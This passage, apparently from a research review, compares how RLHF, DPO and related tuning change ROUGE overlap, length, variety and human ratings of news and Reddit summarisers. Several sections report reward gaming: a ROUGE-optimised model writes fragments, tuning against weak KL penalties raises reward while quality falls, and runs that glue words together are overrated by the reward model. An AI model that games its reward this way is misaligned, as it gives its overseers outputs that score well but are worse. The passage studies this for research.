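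The Mandarin phrasing "not X, but Y", which several reward models favour, is one example. *Not X, but When* tracked it through 12 checkpoints from five model families. It became more common at SFT in all five, and rose again at DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with a DPO checkpoint. In the preference data for those two, the chosen answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely to contain the phrase than the rejected ones, which fits the rise at DPO. But in ten of the 12 checkpoints it appeared less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times in the human texts, so most of these models were moving towards the human rate.

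Preference tuning can also weaken a habit that SFT created. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that answer in 199 attempts. It gave it 14% of the time after SFT and 7% after DPO. On 96 such one-word questions, OLMo's agreement with other models' most common answer rose from 23% to 54% after SFT, then to 58% after DPO. Part of the increase after SFT may reflect the model learning to answer questions at all.

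Kirk and colleagues isolated the effect of RLHF by comparing an SFT summariser with the same model after RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in both wording and meaning, though they contradicted one another about as often as before. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. This second change did not occur when they used the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, so the reward model alone can't account for it.

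A stronger KL penalty should have preserved variety but reduced it further, so real training evidently does not always follow the formula for the exact optimum. The result also applies only to short summaries. In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures work poorly on long answers.

The training data also affects when models lose variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked two versions of Olmo 3 7B across 15 tasks. The version trained on worked reasoning from just two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning at SFT and another 4% at DPO. The version trained on more mixed sources lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. Variety in wording mostly held steady or rose in both, so the models expressed similar content in different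 words. Model size may matter too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that when OLMo-2 wrote stories, SFT narrowed its choices more than DPO did at 7 billion parameters, but less at 13 billion.

Less variety does not necessarily reduce overlap, since a model that always gives its most typical summary may share as many words with the reference answer, on average, as one that varies its phrasing.

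The most visible change at the preference stage may be in layout and length. Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"* prints two answers from Tülu 3 70B to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT version gives four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO version contains similar information but is nearly twice as long, with numbered lists, bold labels and separate parts on applications and challenges, even though its developers used a form of DPO that controls for length. The SFT answer contains "nuanced" and a "not X but Y" sentence, while the DPO answer contains neither. One pair of answers can't establish how often either version uses such wording, but it shows that a model can change its presentation a great deal without using more of the notorious words.

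### From word frequencies to overlap scores

Further training clearly changes Llama's wording, and preference tuning probably accounts for some of the change. But the most overused words are too rare to lower an overlap score by much. The 19 words that Juzek and Ward list as increasing most in frequency make up about 0.07% of Instruct's output. Even if none of them matched the reference, they would lower the share of matching words by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A noticeable fall in ROUGE would have to come from changes in more common words, word order, length or content.

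Word frequencies also don't show which text each word appears in. A model could use every word exactly as often as people do and still use the wrong words in each abstract, while a model that overuses "underscore" could otherwise stay close to every original. Juzek and Ward had the texts needed to score each continuation against the second half of the original abstract, but they reported frequencies over the whole collection.

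The preference experiment also can't show that Llama Instruct writes better abstracts than Llama Base or the scientists, because Instruct generated both abstracts in every pair that participants compared.

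## News summarisers trained on ROUGE and on human ratings

Before anyone tuned large language models on human preferences, researchers used reinforcement learning to raise overlap scores directly. If overlap tracked quality closely, people should have preferred the resulting summaries. Much of this work used CNN/DailyMail, about 300,000 news articles, each with a short reference summary.

### Training on the overlap score itself

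In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) first trained a summariser to reproduce the CNN/DailyMail reference answers, then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the system wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always choosing the most likely next word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if its ROUGE-L was higher than the other's, and less likely if it was lower. Another version combined this reward with the original training loss. People then rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

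| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers only | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then ROUGE-L reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then both together | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest overlap was by far the least readable. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One, about a Formula One race, ended with "In 11 races" and "And", but scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the summary from the system trained only on reference answers scored 41.6. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that systems like the highest-overlap version gain ROUGE by losing some of what they learned about language from predicting the next word. The combined objective preserved that knowledge, much as a KL penalty does in RLHF, and both overlap and ratings improved.

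In translation, the extra overlap had no clear effect on human ratings. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes tuning an English-to-French system on a variant of BLEU designed for single sentences. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. The Google team thought the sample of 500 sentences might be too small, the gain in BLEU might be too slight for people to notice, or BLEU might not match what people value. They left this step out of their experiments on Google's production data.

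Training on ROUGE worked better when it controlled less of the writing. The summariser in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) has one network that picks sentences from the article and another that rewrites them. Only the first was trained on ROUGE, so the reward could not lead the system to write fragments. People ranked its summaries above an earlier system's for relevance and readability. But they could see the reference answers, which may have made them favour similar summaries.

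### One summariser with two rewards

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) replaced the ROUGE reward in that two-part summariser with one learned from human ratings. This is the best controlled of the early comparisons because the rest of the system stayed nearly the same.

Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on existing ratings of 2,500 summaries. These covered 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with four machine summaries and the reference answer, and five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of every summary. The model takes the article and a summary as input, but not the reference answer. BERT, a pretrained language network, converts each text into a list of numbers, and a small network turns the two lists into a score. They trained the model with the same pairwise loss that RLHF uses.

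On summaries held out from training, the reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L. Böhm and colleagues also tested how well each score identified "good" summaries. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two for its article. ROUGE-L identified 43% of the good summaries, and the reward model identified 61%.

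The original summariser's reward was ROUGE-L for each sentence it added, compared with the corresponding sentence of the reference answer, and ROUGE-1 for the finished summary. The new version's reward for each sentence was the amount by which that sentence increased the learned reward. Böhm and colleagues made the new version stop at 1.2 times the length of the reference answer, about the length of the original system's summaries, so length probably explains little of the difference between the two.

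With the learned reward, ROUGE-L fell from 38.5 to 37.5 and ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2, but the mean human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a three-point scale. The new version was rated higher than the old one on 75% of the documents and lower on 15%, with ties on the rest.

Three people rated summaries of only 20 documents, so those percentages represent 15 documents against three. If the raters had no preference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

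The lost overlap, however, came from selecting different sentences, not from a new way of writing. Both versions used the same rewriting network, and the reward affected only which sentences went into it. Some of the gain in ratings may reflect less repetition, since six of the old version's summaries contained redundant sentences and only two of the new version's did.

The baseline matters even more. Böhm and colleagues compared a system trained on the learned reward with one trained to maximise ROUGE, not with an SFT model. Training on almost any other reward would have produced lower ROUGE than that baseline. In their rating data, summaries with higher ROUGE-L tended to have slightly higher human ratings. If that also holds among summaries of the same article, the covariance condition implies that light tuning towards human ratings, starting from a similar mix of summaries, would raise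 ROUGE slightly.

A second experiment by Böhm and colleagues shows how much length can contribute. Three systems summarised 30 articles using only sentences copied from them, and five people rated the summaries.

| System | Reward | ROUGE-L | Average length in tokens | Human rating (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picker from the two-part summariser | ROUGE | 37.8 | 94.5 | 1.66 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 36.6 | 83.4 | 2.27 |
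| NeuralTD | Learned from ratings | 36.5 | 85.6 | 2.52 |

The system with the most overlap had the lowest rating, but it also wrote the longest summaries, and Böhm and colleagues attribute its higher ROUGE to their length. Refresh and NeuralTD wrote summaries of similar length and had almost equal ROUGE-L scores, but people preferred NeuralTD. The two systems differ in more than their rewards, so this comparison is rougher than the first, but it gives little evidence that improving ratings must lower overlap.

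### RLHF from two starting models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, compares summarisers before and after RLHF. The team used GPT-2, a small language model by later standards, and collected 60,000 human labels for CNN/DailyMail summaries. They applied RLHF separately to the pretrained model and to a version already trained on the reference summaries with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

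| Model | ROUGE-L before RLHF | ROUGE-L after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| After SFT | 36.7 | 37.1 |

RLHF raised overlap from both starting points, and much more from the weaker one. Labellers preferred the model that had RLHF without SFT to the SFT model on 80% of articles, although its ROUGE-L was 3.4 points lower. This apparent trade-off comes from comparing RLHF with SFT, which used the reference answers as targets, and not from RLHF lowering the overlap of the model it started from.

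RLHF clearly raised human approval only for the pretrained model. Labellers preferred its RLHF-tuned version to the original on 91% of articles. The team did not directly compare the SFT model with its RLHF-tuned version. Labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to the SFT model's summary 89% of the time, and to the tuned version's summary 85% of the time, which suggests a small improvement at most.

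Even the 80% preference needs some caution. The winning model had learned to copy whole sentences from the article, and did so 98% of the time. Copying made its summaries accurate. The team found no unsupported statements in 29 of 30, compared with 19 of 30 for the SFT model. But copied text is also quick to check, and the team concluded that they had failed to notice labellers who were mainly rewarding copying.

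### Reference answers made from website highlights

The labellers in that study also preferred the copying model's summaries to the reference answers on 84% of articles. One reason is that the reference answers in CNN/DailyMail are bullet-point highlights that the two websites published alongside their articles, and these were never meant to stand alone as summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave the reference highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Length explains most of the gap. The first three sentences were about 50% longer than the highlights and so covered more, and the researchers estimated by regression that they would have scored 5.68 at the same length. The labellers were also told to be lenient about choppy sentences, because the highlights were originally bullet points.

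Stiennon and colleagues then read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which a labeller had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the highlights. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point of the article, often because their writers could assume that readers had seen the headline. In ten the highlights contained information that was not in the article. A summariser could only guess at that information, and it gets no ROUGE credit for stating a key point that the highlights left out.

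ROUGE was weak at choosing between two summaries by the same SFT model. It agreed with individual labellers 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It agreed with the combined verdict of several labellers 75% of the time, although on far fewer comparisons. The lower figure is therefore partly due to disagreement among labellers.

Even with these reference answers, overlap and human ratings can rise together. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023), 20 people rated CNN/DailyMail summaries from a small model, T5-base, trained with five different methods. Average ratings ranged from 2.92 to 3.88 and supported the ROUGE gains the study reports for its new method.

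### GPT-3 against summarisers trained on the highlights

By 2022 a general-purpose model could summarise news from a one-line instruction, without training on the highlights. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) with BRIO, then the best summariser trained on CNN/DailyMail, and T0, a model trained on many tasks. Readers chose among the three systems' summaries of 100 CNN articles from 2022, which were too recent to be in the standard datasets. By majority vote, GPT-3 was best on 58% of the articles and BRIO on 36%. But on 500 older CNN articles with reference answers, GPT-3's ROUGE-L was 24.7 and BRIO's was 31.4.

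This gap seems to come partly from different content and partly from different wording. Goyal and colleagues also used QAEval, which tests whether a summary answers questions drawn from the reference answer. BRIO scored 0.211 and GPT-3 scored 0.159, so GPT-3 conveyed less of what the highlights contained. PEGASUS, another model trained on the highlights, scored 0.160, almost the same as GPT-3, yet its ROUGE-L was 3.5 points higher. Wording is a more likely cause of that difference than missing facts, although length may also have contributed. GPT-3's summaries of the 2022 articles were roughly 68 words long, and BRIO's were 58.

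People clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries overall, but all three readers of an article chose GPT-3's as the best less than 30% of the time.

This result is not an effect of RLHF, because text-davinci-002 was trained without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Goyal and colleagues wrote that they did not know exactly how OpenAI had trained the model. According to a description OpenAI published later, which *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* relays, it had been through SFT on human-written examples and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Human ratings therefore helped to choose its training examples, but only its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF.

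In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to ten language models. They classed four as instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them to follow requests. Three of these were from OpenAI, including text-davinci-002 and a smaller model that OpenAI says it trained in the same way. The fourth was a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, for which they cite *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It was probably the only one of the ten trained with RLHF. Its summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles had an average relevance rating of 4.33 out of 5, the same as those of OPT, a larger model from Meta without instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues did not test the Anthropic model as it was before RLHF, so their results cannot show how RLHF affected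 its ratings or its overlap.

Their experiment does show that imitating poor reference answers can make a good summariser worse. It also covered XSum, a set of BBC articles in which the reference answer is the article's opening sentence. Raters judged only 37% of the XSum reference answers faithful to the article, partly because the rest of the text may not repeat what the opening said. Given only an instruction, text-davinci-002 wrote faithful summaries 97% of the time, but this fell to 77% when Zhang and colleagues put five XSum reference answers in the prompt as examples.

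### Whether better reference answers help

To obtain better reference answers, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset. Three writers summarised each article, each in about 50 words. Raters had judged 64% of the original reference answers faithful, averaged over the two datasets. They judged 93% of the freelancers' summaries faithful, and also found them more coherent and relevant.

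On XSum, systems with higher ROUGE-L against the original reference answers tended to be rated less faithful, with a rank correlation of −0.27. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed ROUGE-L against the freelancers' summaries, the correlation became clearly positive. Better reference answers therefore did restore agreement between ROUGE-L and human ratings of faithfulness.

They did not run the same test for relevance or coherence, or on CNN/DailyMail, where ROUGE-L and the human ratings disagreed in a different way. On that dataset, the systems' ROUGE-L scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with their relevance ratings, even with the original highlights as references. The main error was that ROUGE-L ranked the summarisers trained on the highlights above language models that people rated at least as highly. It is unknown whether using the freelancers' summaries as references would correct this.

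Good summaries can differ greatly in wording. The passages that text-davinci-002 copied from the articles averaged 12 words, while those the freelancers copied averaged two. Six people compared the two kinds of summary at nearly equal length. Overall, they chose each about equally often, but individuals consistently preferred one or the other. One of the six had also written summaries for the project, copying little, as the freelancers usually did, but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. A model tuned on this person's choices could therefore move away from the wording of the reference summaries that the same person wrote.

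## Reddit summaries tuned on human comparisons

The news experiments seldom measured both overlap and human approval for one model before and after preference tuning, and many of their reference answers were poor summaries. Stiennon and colleagues ran a cleaner test using Reddit posts. They avoided training on news partly because copying the opening sentences works well as a way to summarize news articles but badly for Reddit posts.

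### Training the summarisers

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary labelled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million such posts and kept 123,169, roughly two thirds of them about relationships. They used each poster's own summary as the reference answer, and dropped summaries shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48 to limit the effect of length on quality.

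The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. After SFT on the reference answers, each model was trained with PPO on a million sampled summaries, using $\beta = 0.05$ and a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. By the end, the 6.7B model had a KL divergence of 14 from its starting point, so a typical summary it wrote was about $e^{14}$, or a million, times as likely as it had been before tuning. This is heavy tuning, so predictions that hold only for light tuning may fail.

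Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the reference answers. They preferred the tuned 1.3B model's summaries 61% of the time, but preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size only 43% of the time. They preferred the tuned 6.7B model's summaries about 70% of the time. In separate ratings, labellers gave the top overall score of 7 to 45% of the tuned 6.7B model's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference answers. The biggest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information a summary included.

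### ROUGE at different temperatures

The effect of tuning on ROUGE depended on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, the tuned models had slightly lower ROUGE than the supervised ones, but they had higher ROUGE at higher temperatures.

Stiennon and colleagues took the drop in ROUGE at temperature 0 as further evidence that ROUGE correlates poorly with human preferences. Temperature 0 is the relevant setting for their headline result because they also used it for their human evaluations, in which people preferred the tuned summaries even though overlap had fallen slightly. But overlap rose at higher temperatures, so tuning did not simply teach the models to avoid the references' wording.

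A likely explanation is that a supervised model writes worse summaries when sampled randomly, and tuning makes those bad summaries rarer. For the supervised models, lowering the temperature raised ROUGE more than using a larger model did. A supervised model sampled at a high temperature therefore resembles the weaker starting model in the earlier example with invented numbers, where tuning raised overlap mainly by removing off-topic answers. At temperature 0 there are fewer bad summaries to remove, so other changes, such as added length and detail, affect the score more.

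The project's data also allow a rough check of the covariance condition. Stiennon and colleagues sampled pairs of summaries from the same model at temperature 0.7 and counted how often different measures scored the same summary higher. Their 6.7B reward model agreed with ROUGE on 59.2% of pairs from the 1.3B supervised model and 58.4% of pairs from the 6.7B one. So among summaries the starting models would write, those with higher rewards tended to overlap slightly more with the reference. Light tuning should therefore raise the average ROUGE of sampled summaries, which fits the result at higher temperatures. The check is rough because agreement rates ignore the size of the differences and the actual tuning was heavy.

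### One post scored by hand

One of the paper's examples shows how overlap can fall slightly while a summary gains detail. A 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, a trip to the beach. His own summary calls it a "first date after 3 years in a relationship", says he is terrified, and asks what to bring and do. The supervised 6.7B model's summary mentions the beach and a girl he met a few days ago, and asks the same questions. The tuned model's summary adds that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling there, and that he is nervous and excited.

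| Score ($F_1$) | Supervised model, 25 words | Tuned model, 28 words |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Each summary shares 11 words with the 21-word reference, so the lower ROUGE-1 comes entirely from the tuned summary's three extra words. Its "nervous" does not count as a match for the reference's "terrified". ROUGE-L falls more because fewer of the shared words appear in the same order as in the reference, while ROUGE-2 rises because the tuned summary contains "what to do". Stiennon and colleagues chose this example because it is short, so it illustrates how the scores are calculated but does not show what is typical.

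### Choosing between two summaries by the same model

ROUGE can also stop distinguishing a tuned model's better summaries from its worse ones. The pairs sampled at temperature 0.7 test this.

| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE and a labeller | Two labellers | 6.7B reward model and a labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 57.7% | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B supervised | 56.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
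| 6.7B tuned | 49.9% | 60.4% | 62.3% |

ROUGE predicted which of the tuned model's summaries labellers would prefer no better than chance. But labellers also agreed less with each other on these pairs, so the pairs were probably harder to judge. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF makes a model's summaries of the same post more alike, which leaves labellers fewer differences to compare.

Labellers' agreement with one another fell from about 21 points above chance to about 10. If ROUGE had lost the same share of its advantage over chance, it would have agreed with labellers about 53.5% of the time. It agreed 49.9% of the time, which is 1.7 standard errors lower (one standard error is 2.1 points). The labellers' own agreement rate of 60.4% has a standard error of 5.9 points. Harder comparisons could therefore explain much of the drop in ROUGE's agreement. The reward model still predicted labellers'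 choices better than chance on the same pairs, so those choices were not random.

Length may account for some of the rest. For the supervised 6.7B model, the longer summary of a pair had the higher ROUGE score 60.2% of the time, and labellers preferred it 56.9% of the time, so picking the longer summary predicted their choices as well as ROUGE did. For the tuned model, labellers still preferred the longer summary 55.8% of the time, but it had the higher ROUGE score only 50.3% of the time. Supervised summaries were slightly shorter on average than the references, so extra words could bring them closer in length. The tuned summaries were already longer, so extra words were less likely to improve their $F_1$.

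### Selecting the summary with the highest ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE as a target without further training. The 1.3B supervised model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and the researchers kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. They repeated this with reward models instead of ROUGE and had labellers compare the selected summaries with the reference answers.

When summaries were selected by ROUGE, the labellers' preference for them peaked after less selection and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, then declined faster as selection continued. This agrees with the results of training news summarisers on ROUGE, but it rules out the explanation that the summaries' faults are a side effect of reinforcement learning, because the summaries with the highest ROUGE here came from an unchanged model.

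Reward models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Stiennon and colleagues tuned models against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, labellers at first liked the summaries more. As the penalties weakened further, labellers liked the summaries less even though predicted approval kept rising, and eventually higher rewards went with worse summaries.

### The same models on news articles

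Stiennon and colleagues tested the models they had trained only on Reddit posts on news articles from CNN/DailyMail. The tuned models had higher ROUGE than the supervised ones, and labellers also rated their summaries higher. For the 6.7B models, tuning raised the average rating from 4.41 to 5.25 out of 7.

Summary length may explain why ROUGE rose on news articles but fell slightly on Reddit. The supervised 6.7B model's news summaries averaged 127 characters and the tuned model's 175, while the reference highlights averaged 314. Both models' summaries were far shorter than the references, so the tuned model's extra text could include more of the references' words without making the summaries too long. On Reddit, the supervised models' summaries were already almost as long as the references, and the tuned models' summaries were longer than the references.

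Length also explains some, but probably not all, of the increase in ratings. Ratings rose by 0.38 points per 100 extra characters among the supervised model's summaries and by 0.87 among the tuned model's. At those rates, the 48 extra characters would account for 0.18 to 0.42 points of the 0.84-point improvement.

A 6.7B model trained with SFT on the news highlights scored much higher on ROUGE than the tuned Reddit model, but its average rating was only slightly higher, at 5.4. As with GPT-3, training on a dataset's references raised ROUGE much more than it raised readers' ratings. The highlights' known flaws make this comparison harder to interpret, but both Reddit-trained models were scored against the same highlights, so those flaws can't easily explain why tuning raised ROUGE.

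### Tuning without reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues used the same Reddit posts and human comparisons but replaced PPO with a simpler method, SLiC-HF. They began with T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, and gave it SFT on the reference answers. For each training post, the model then wrote eight summaries, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, sorted them into better and worse. For a better summary $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, the training loss is

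$$L = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(\bar{y} \mid x)$$

The first part becomes zero once the model's log-probability for the better summary exceeds that for the worse one by the margin $\delta$. The last part replaces a KL penalty by training the model to reproduce a target summary $\bar{y}$, either the reference answer or the best of the model's own samples.

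Zhao and colleagues compared this with further SFT, either on the model's own best samples or on the summaries labellers had preferred in the original comparisons.

| Training | Average words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Win rate over references, by ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.6 | 35.10 | 26.81 | 44.96% |
| More SFT, on summaries labellers preferred | 31.2 | 33.02 | 24.57 | 51.65% |
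| More SFT, on own best-ranked samples | 28.3 | 35.39 | 26.56 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, with best samples as target | 37.5 | 34.69 | 25.54 | 85.51% |
| SLiC-HF, with references as target | 38.0 | 34.49 | 25.35 | 86.21% |

SLiC-HF lowered ROUGE-L by 1.27 points while nearly doubling the win rate. That win rate came from the same ranking model that had chosen the training pairs, so Zhao and colleagues also had people judge summaries of 100 posts. Three people compared four summaries of each post: the reference and one each from the SFT model, the model with more SFT on its best samples, and SLiC-HF. By majority vote, the SLiC-HF summary was best 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the other two 5% each. People also judged 96.6% of the SLiC-HF summaries factual, against 94.9% of the SFT model's, so there is no sign that tuning gained approval by adding errors.

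More SFT on the best-ranked samples raised the win rate, as judged by the ranking model, by 20 points. It lowered ROUGE-L by only 0.25 points, and ROUGE-1 rose slightly. A higher win rate therefore doesn't require a noticeable loss of overlap. But people saw a smaller improvement, rating the quality of these summaries 3.32 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.10 for the SFT model and 3.82 for SLiC-HF. In these experiments, SLiC-HF, which people liked much more, also lengthened summaries the most and lowered ROUGE more.

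The size of the drop in ROUGE doesn't indicate how much a model has improved. More SFT on the summaries that labellers preferred reduced overlap the most of any method in the table and increased approval the least. Those summaries came from many other models, and labellers could prefer a summary merely because the alternative was worse. Including the reference answers in the SLiC-HF loss didn't prevent ROUGE from falling either, and the version trained towards references scored slightly lower than the version trained towards its own best samples.

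Making the model larger raised both ROUGE-L and win rate. With 11 billion parameters, the SFT model reached a ROUGE-L of 28.38 and a win rate of 62.3%. SLiC-HF then lowered its ROUGE-L to 26.63 and raised its win rate to 96.1%. The large tuned model's ROUGE-L was almost the same as that of the small SFT model, whose win rate was 45%. The trade-off in these experiments is therefore specific to tuning from a given starting model and doesn't hold across models in general.

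### Separating length from quality

SLiC-HF's summaries grew by 59%, so length could affect both sides of the comparison. On the overlap side, the averages allow an estimate. If the ROUGE scores are $F_1$, as is usual, then with references averaging 27.1 words there were about 8.9 matching words per summary before tuning and 11.2 after:

$$0.351 \times \frac{23.6 + 27.1}{2} \approx 8.9, \qquad 0.347 \times \frac{37.5 + 27.1}{2} \approx 11.2$$

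The tuned summaries therefore probably contained about 41% of the reference's words, up from 33%. ROUGE-1 still fell because precision dropped from about 38% to 30%. Only about 17% of the added words matched the reference, just under the rate needed to keep $F_1$ steady. These are estimates from averages, and some of the new matches may be common words such as "the". Still, they suggest that ROUGE-1 fell mainly because the summaries got longer, not because they were reworded.

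On the approval side, Stiennon and colleagues estimated what labellers would have preferred at equal length. They fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, which can be written as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + \gamma \log \frac{\text{length of } A}{\text{length of } B}\right)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ measure the quality of the systems that wrote the summaries, and $\gamma$ measures the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term. This lowered the tuned 6.7B model's win rate over the references by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the tuned model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. The tuned model also beat the supervised one at every length they examined.

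Zhao and colleagues instead grouped summaries by their length relative to the reference and compared average ratings within each group. SLiC-HF's summaries still rated clearly higher than the SFT model's. People also preferred them 66% of the time to those of Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7B model, which was tuned with PPO, but SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, averaging 36.9 words compared with 33.0. At similar lengths, the two models did about equally well.

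Both experiments therefore show that people liked the tuned summaries for more than their length. But neither reports ROUGE for summaries of equal length, so it is unclear whether the tuned models' summaries would score lower if they were as short as the supervised ones.

The growth in length probably comes partly from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The human comparisons show only a slight tendency towards longer text. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reports a median of 32 tokens for the preferred summaries and 30 for the rejected ones.

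### Replications that report ROUGE

Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* describes a later replication of the experiment with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, and trlX, a training library from CarperAI. ROUGE was lower after PPO than after SFT, as in the original. The tutorial includes no human test but invites readers to judge some sample summaries.

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, measured the drop in ROUGE-L on CarperAI's public GPT-J models. The score fell from 26.01 after SFT to 23.28 after PPO when the models always chose the most likely token, and from 26.74 to 23.55 with beam search. These are probably the same models as in the earlier result, or close relatives, so the two results should not count as independent confirmations.

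Some of that loss may reflect worse summaries. Choi and colleagues also used AlignScore, a neural measure of how well a source text supports a summary. After PPO, it fell from 83.5 to 75.9 out of 100, whereas human judgements of accuracy improved slightly in the two earlier experiments. AlignScore is an automatic score, though, and can be wrong.

DPO had a different effect when Choi and colleagues applied it to the same SFT model with the same kind of human comparisons. ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 26.01 to 26.28, and AlignScore fell by only one point. They used $\beta = 0.5$, ten times the value in the original PPO experiment, which should keep the model closer to its starting point.

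*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful replication for judging whether there is a trade-off, because it measured overlap, approval and distance from the starting model together. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, another open model, with DPO, PPO and their own method, DR-PO, using three random seeds for each. In DR-PO, the model continues human-written summaries from random points during training, and a reward model scores the result. GPT-4 compared each system's summaries with the references on 600 posts.

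| Model | Win rate over references, by GPT-4 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | KL divergence from SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.6% | 32.2 | 12.3 | 24.9 | – |
| DPO | 52.6% | 30.0 | 7.9 | 22.1 | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 33.7 | 12.0 | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 33.7 | 11.9 | 25.1 | 16.8 |

PPO nearly doubled the win rate and barely changed ROUGE. The differences in ROUGE among SFT, PPO and DR-PO are smaller than the variation between runs. DPO's ROUGE-2 fell by a third, and its win rate rose less than PPO's. DPO also moved more than twice as far from the SFT model as PPO did. In this experiment, the loss of overlap tracked distance from the SFT model rather than win rate. PPO preserved overlap as well as DR-PO did, even though it didn't share DR-PO's practice on human-written summaries.

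The same models were much weaker on news articles, where the judge's win rates and the ROUGE-L scores put them in the same order. DR-PO had the highest win rate over the highlights, 12.0%, followed by a model with SFT on news at 10.5%, PPO at 8.5% and DPO at 6.0%. ROUGE-L fell from 22.9 for DR-PO to 15.7 for DPO. Unlike Stiennon and colleagues' comparison, this result cannot show whether tuning raised or lowered overlap on news, because Chang and colleagues do not report how the Reddit SFT model did there.

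This replication measures approval with a model judge, as later work on Reddit summaries often does. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) used GPT-4o to compare tuned models' summaries with the references, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used GPT-4 to compare them with an SFT model's. These win rates can show which tuning method a judge prefers, but they don't measure textual overlap.

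Huang and colleagues ran a more detailed replication with Pythia models of three sizes, using four random seeds for each. They report ROUGE only for the SFT models, where it rose with model size. GPT-3.5 preferred the best tuned 6.9B model's summaries to the references nearly 80% of the time, and preferred PPO summaries to SFT summaries at every length. Normalising rewards during training made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, but models trained with and without it did about equally well at similar lengths. A small technical choice can therefore change the win rate, and potentially ROUGE, by changing summary length.

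Two of Huang and colleagues' 1B runs went badly wrong. The KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and the training objective, including the KL penalty, ended higher than in the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The models had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". Huang and colleagues give no ROUGE scores for these summaries, but ROUGE would treat each such string as a single word and find almost no overlap with the reference. A low ROUGE score would have correctly reflected the poor quality of these summaries, which the reward model scored too highly.

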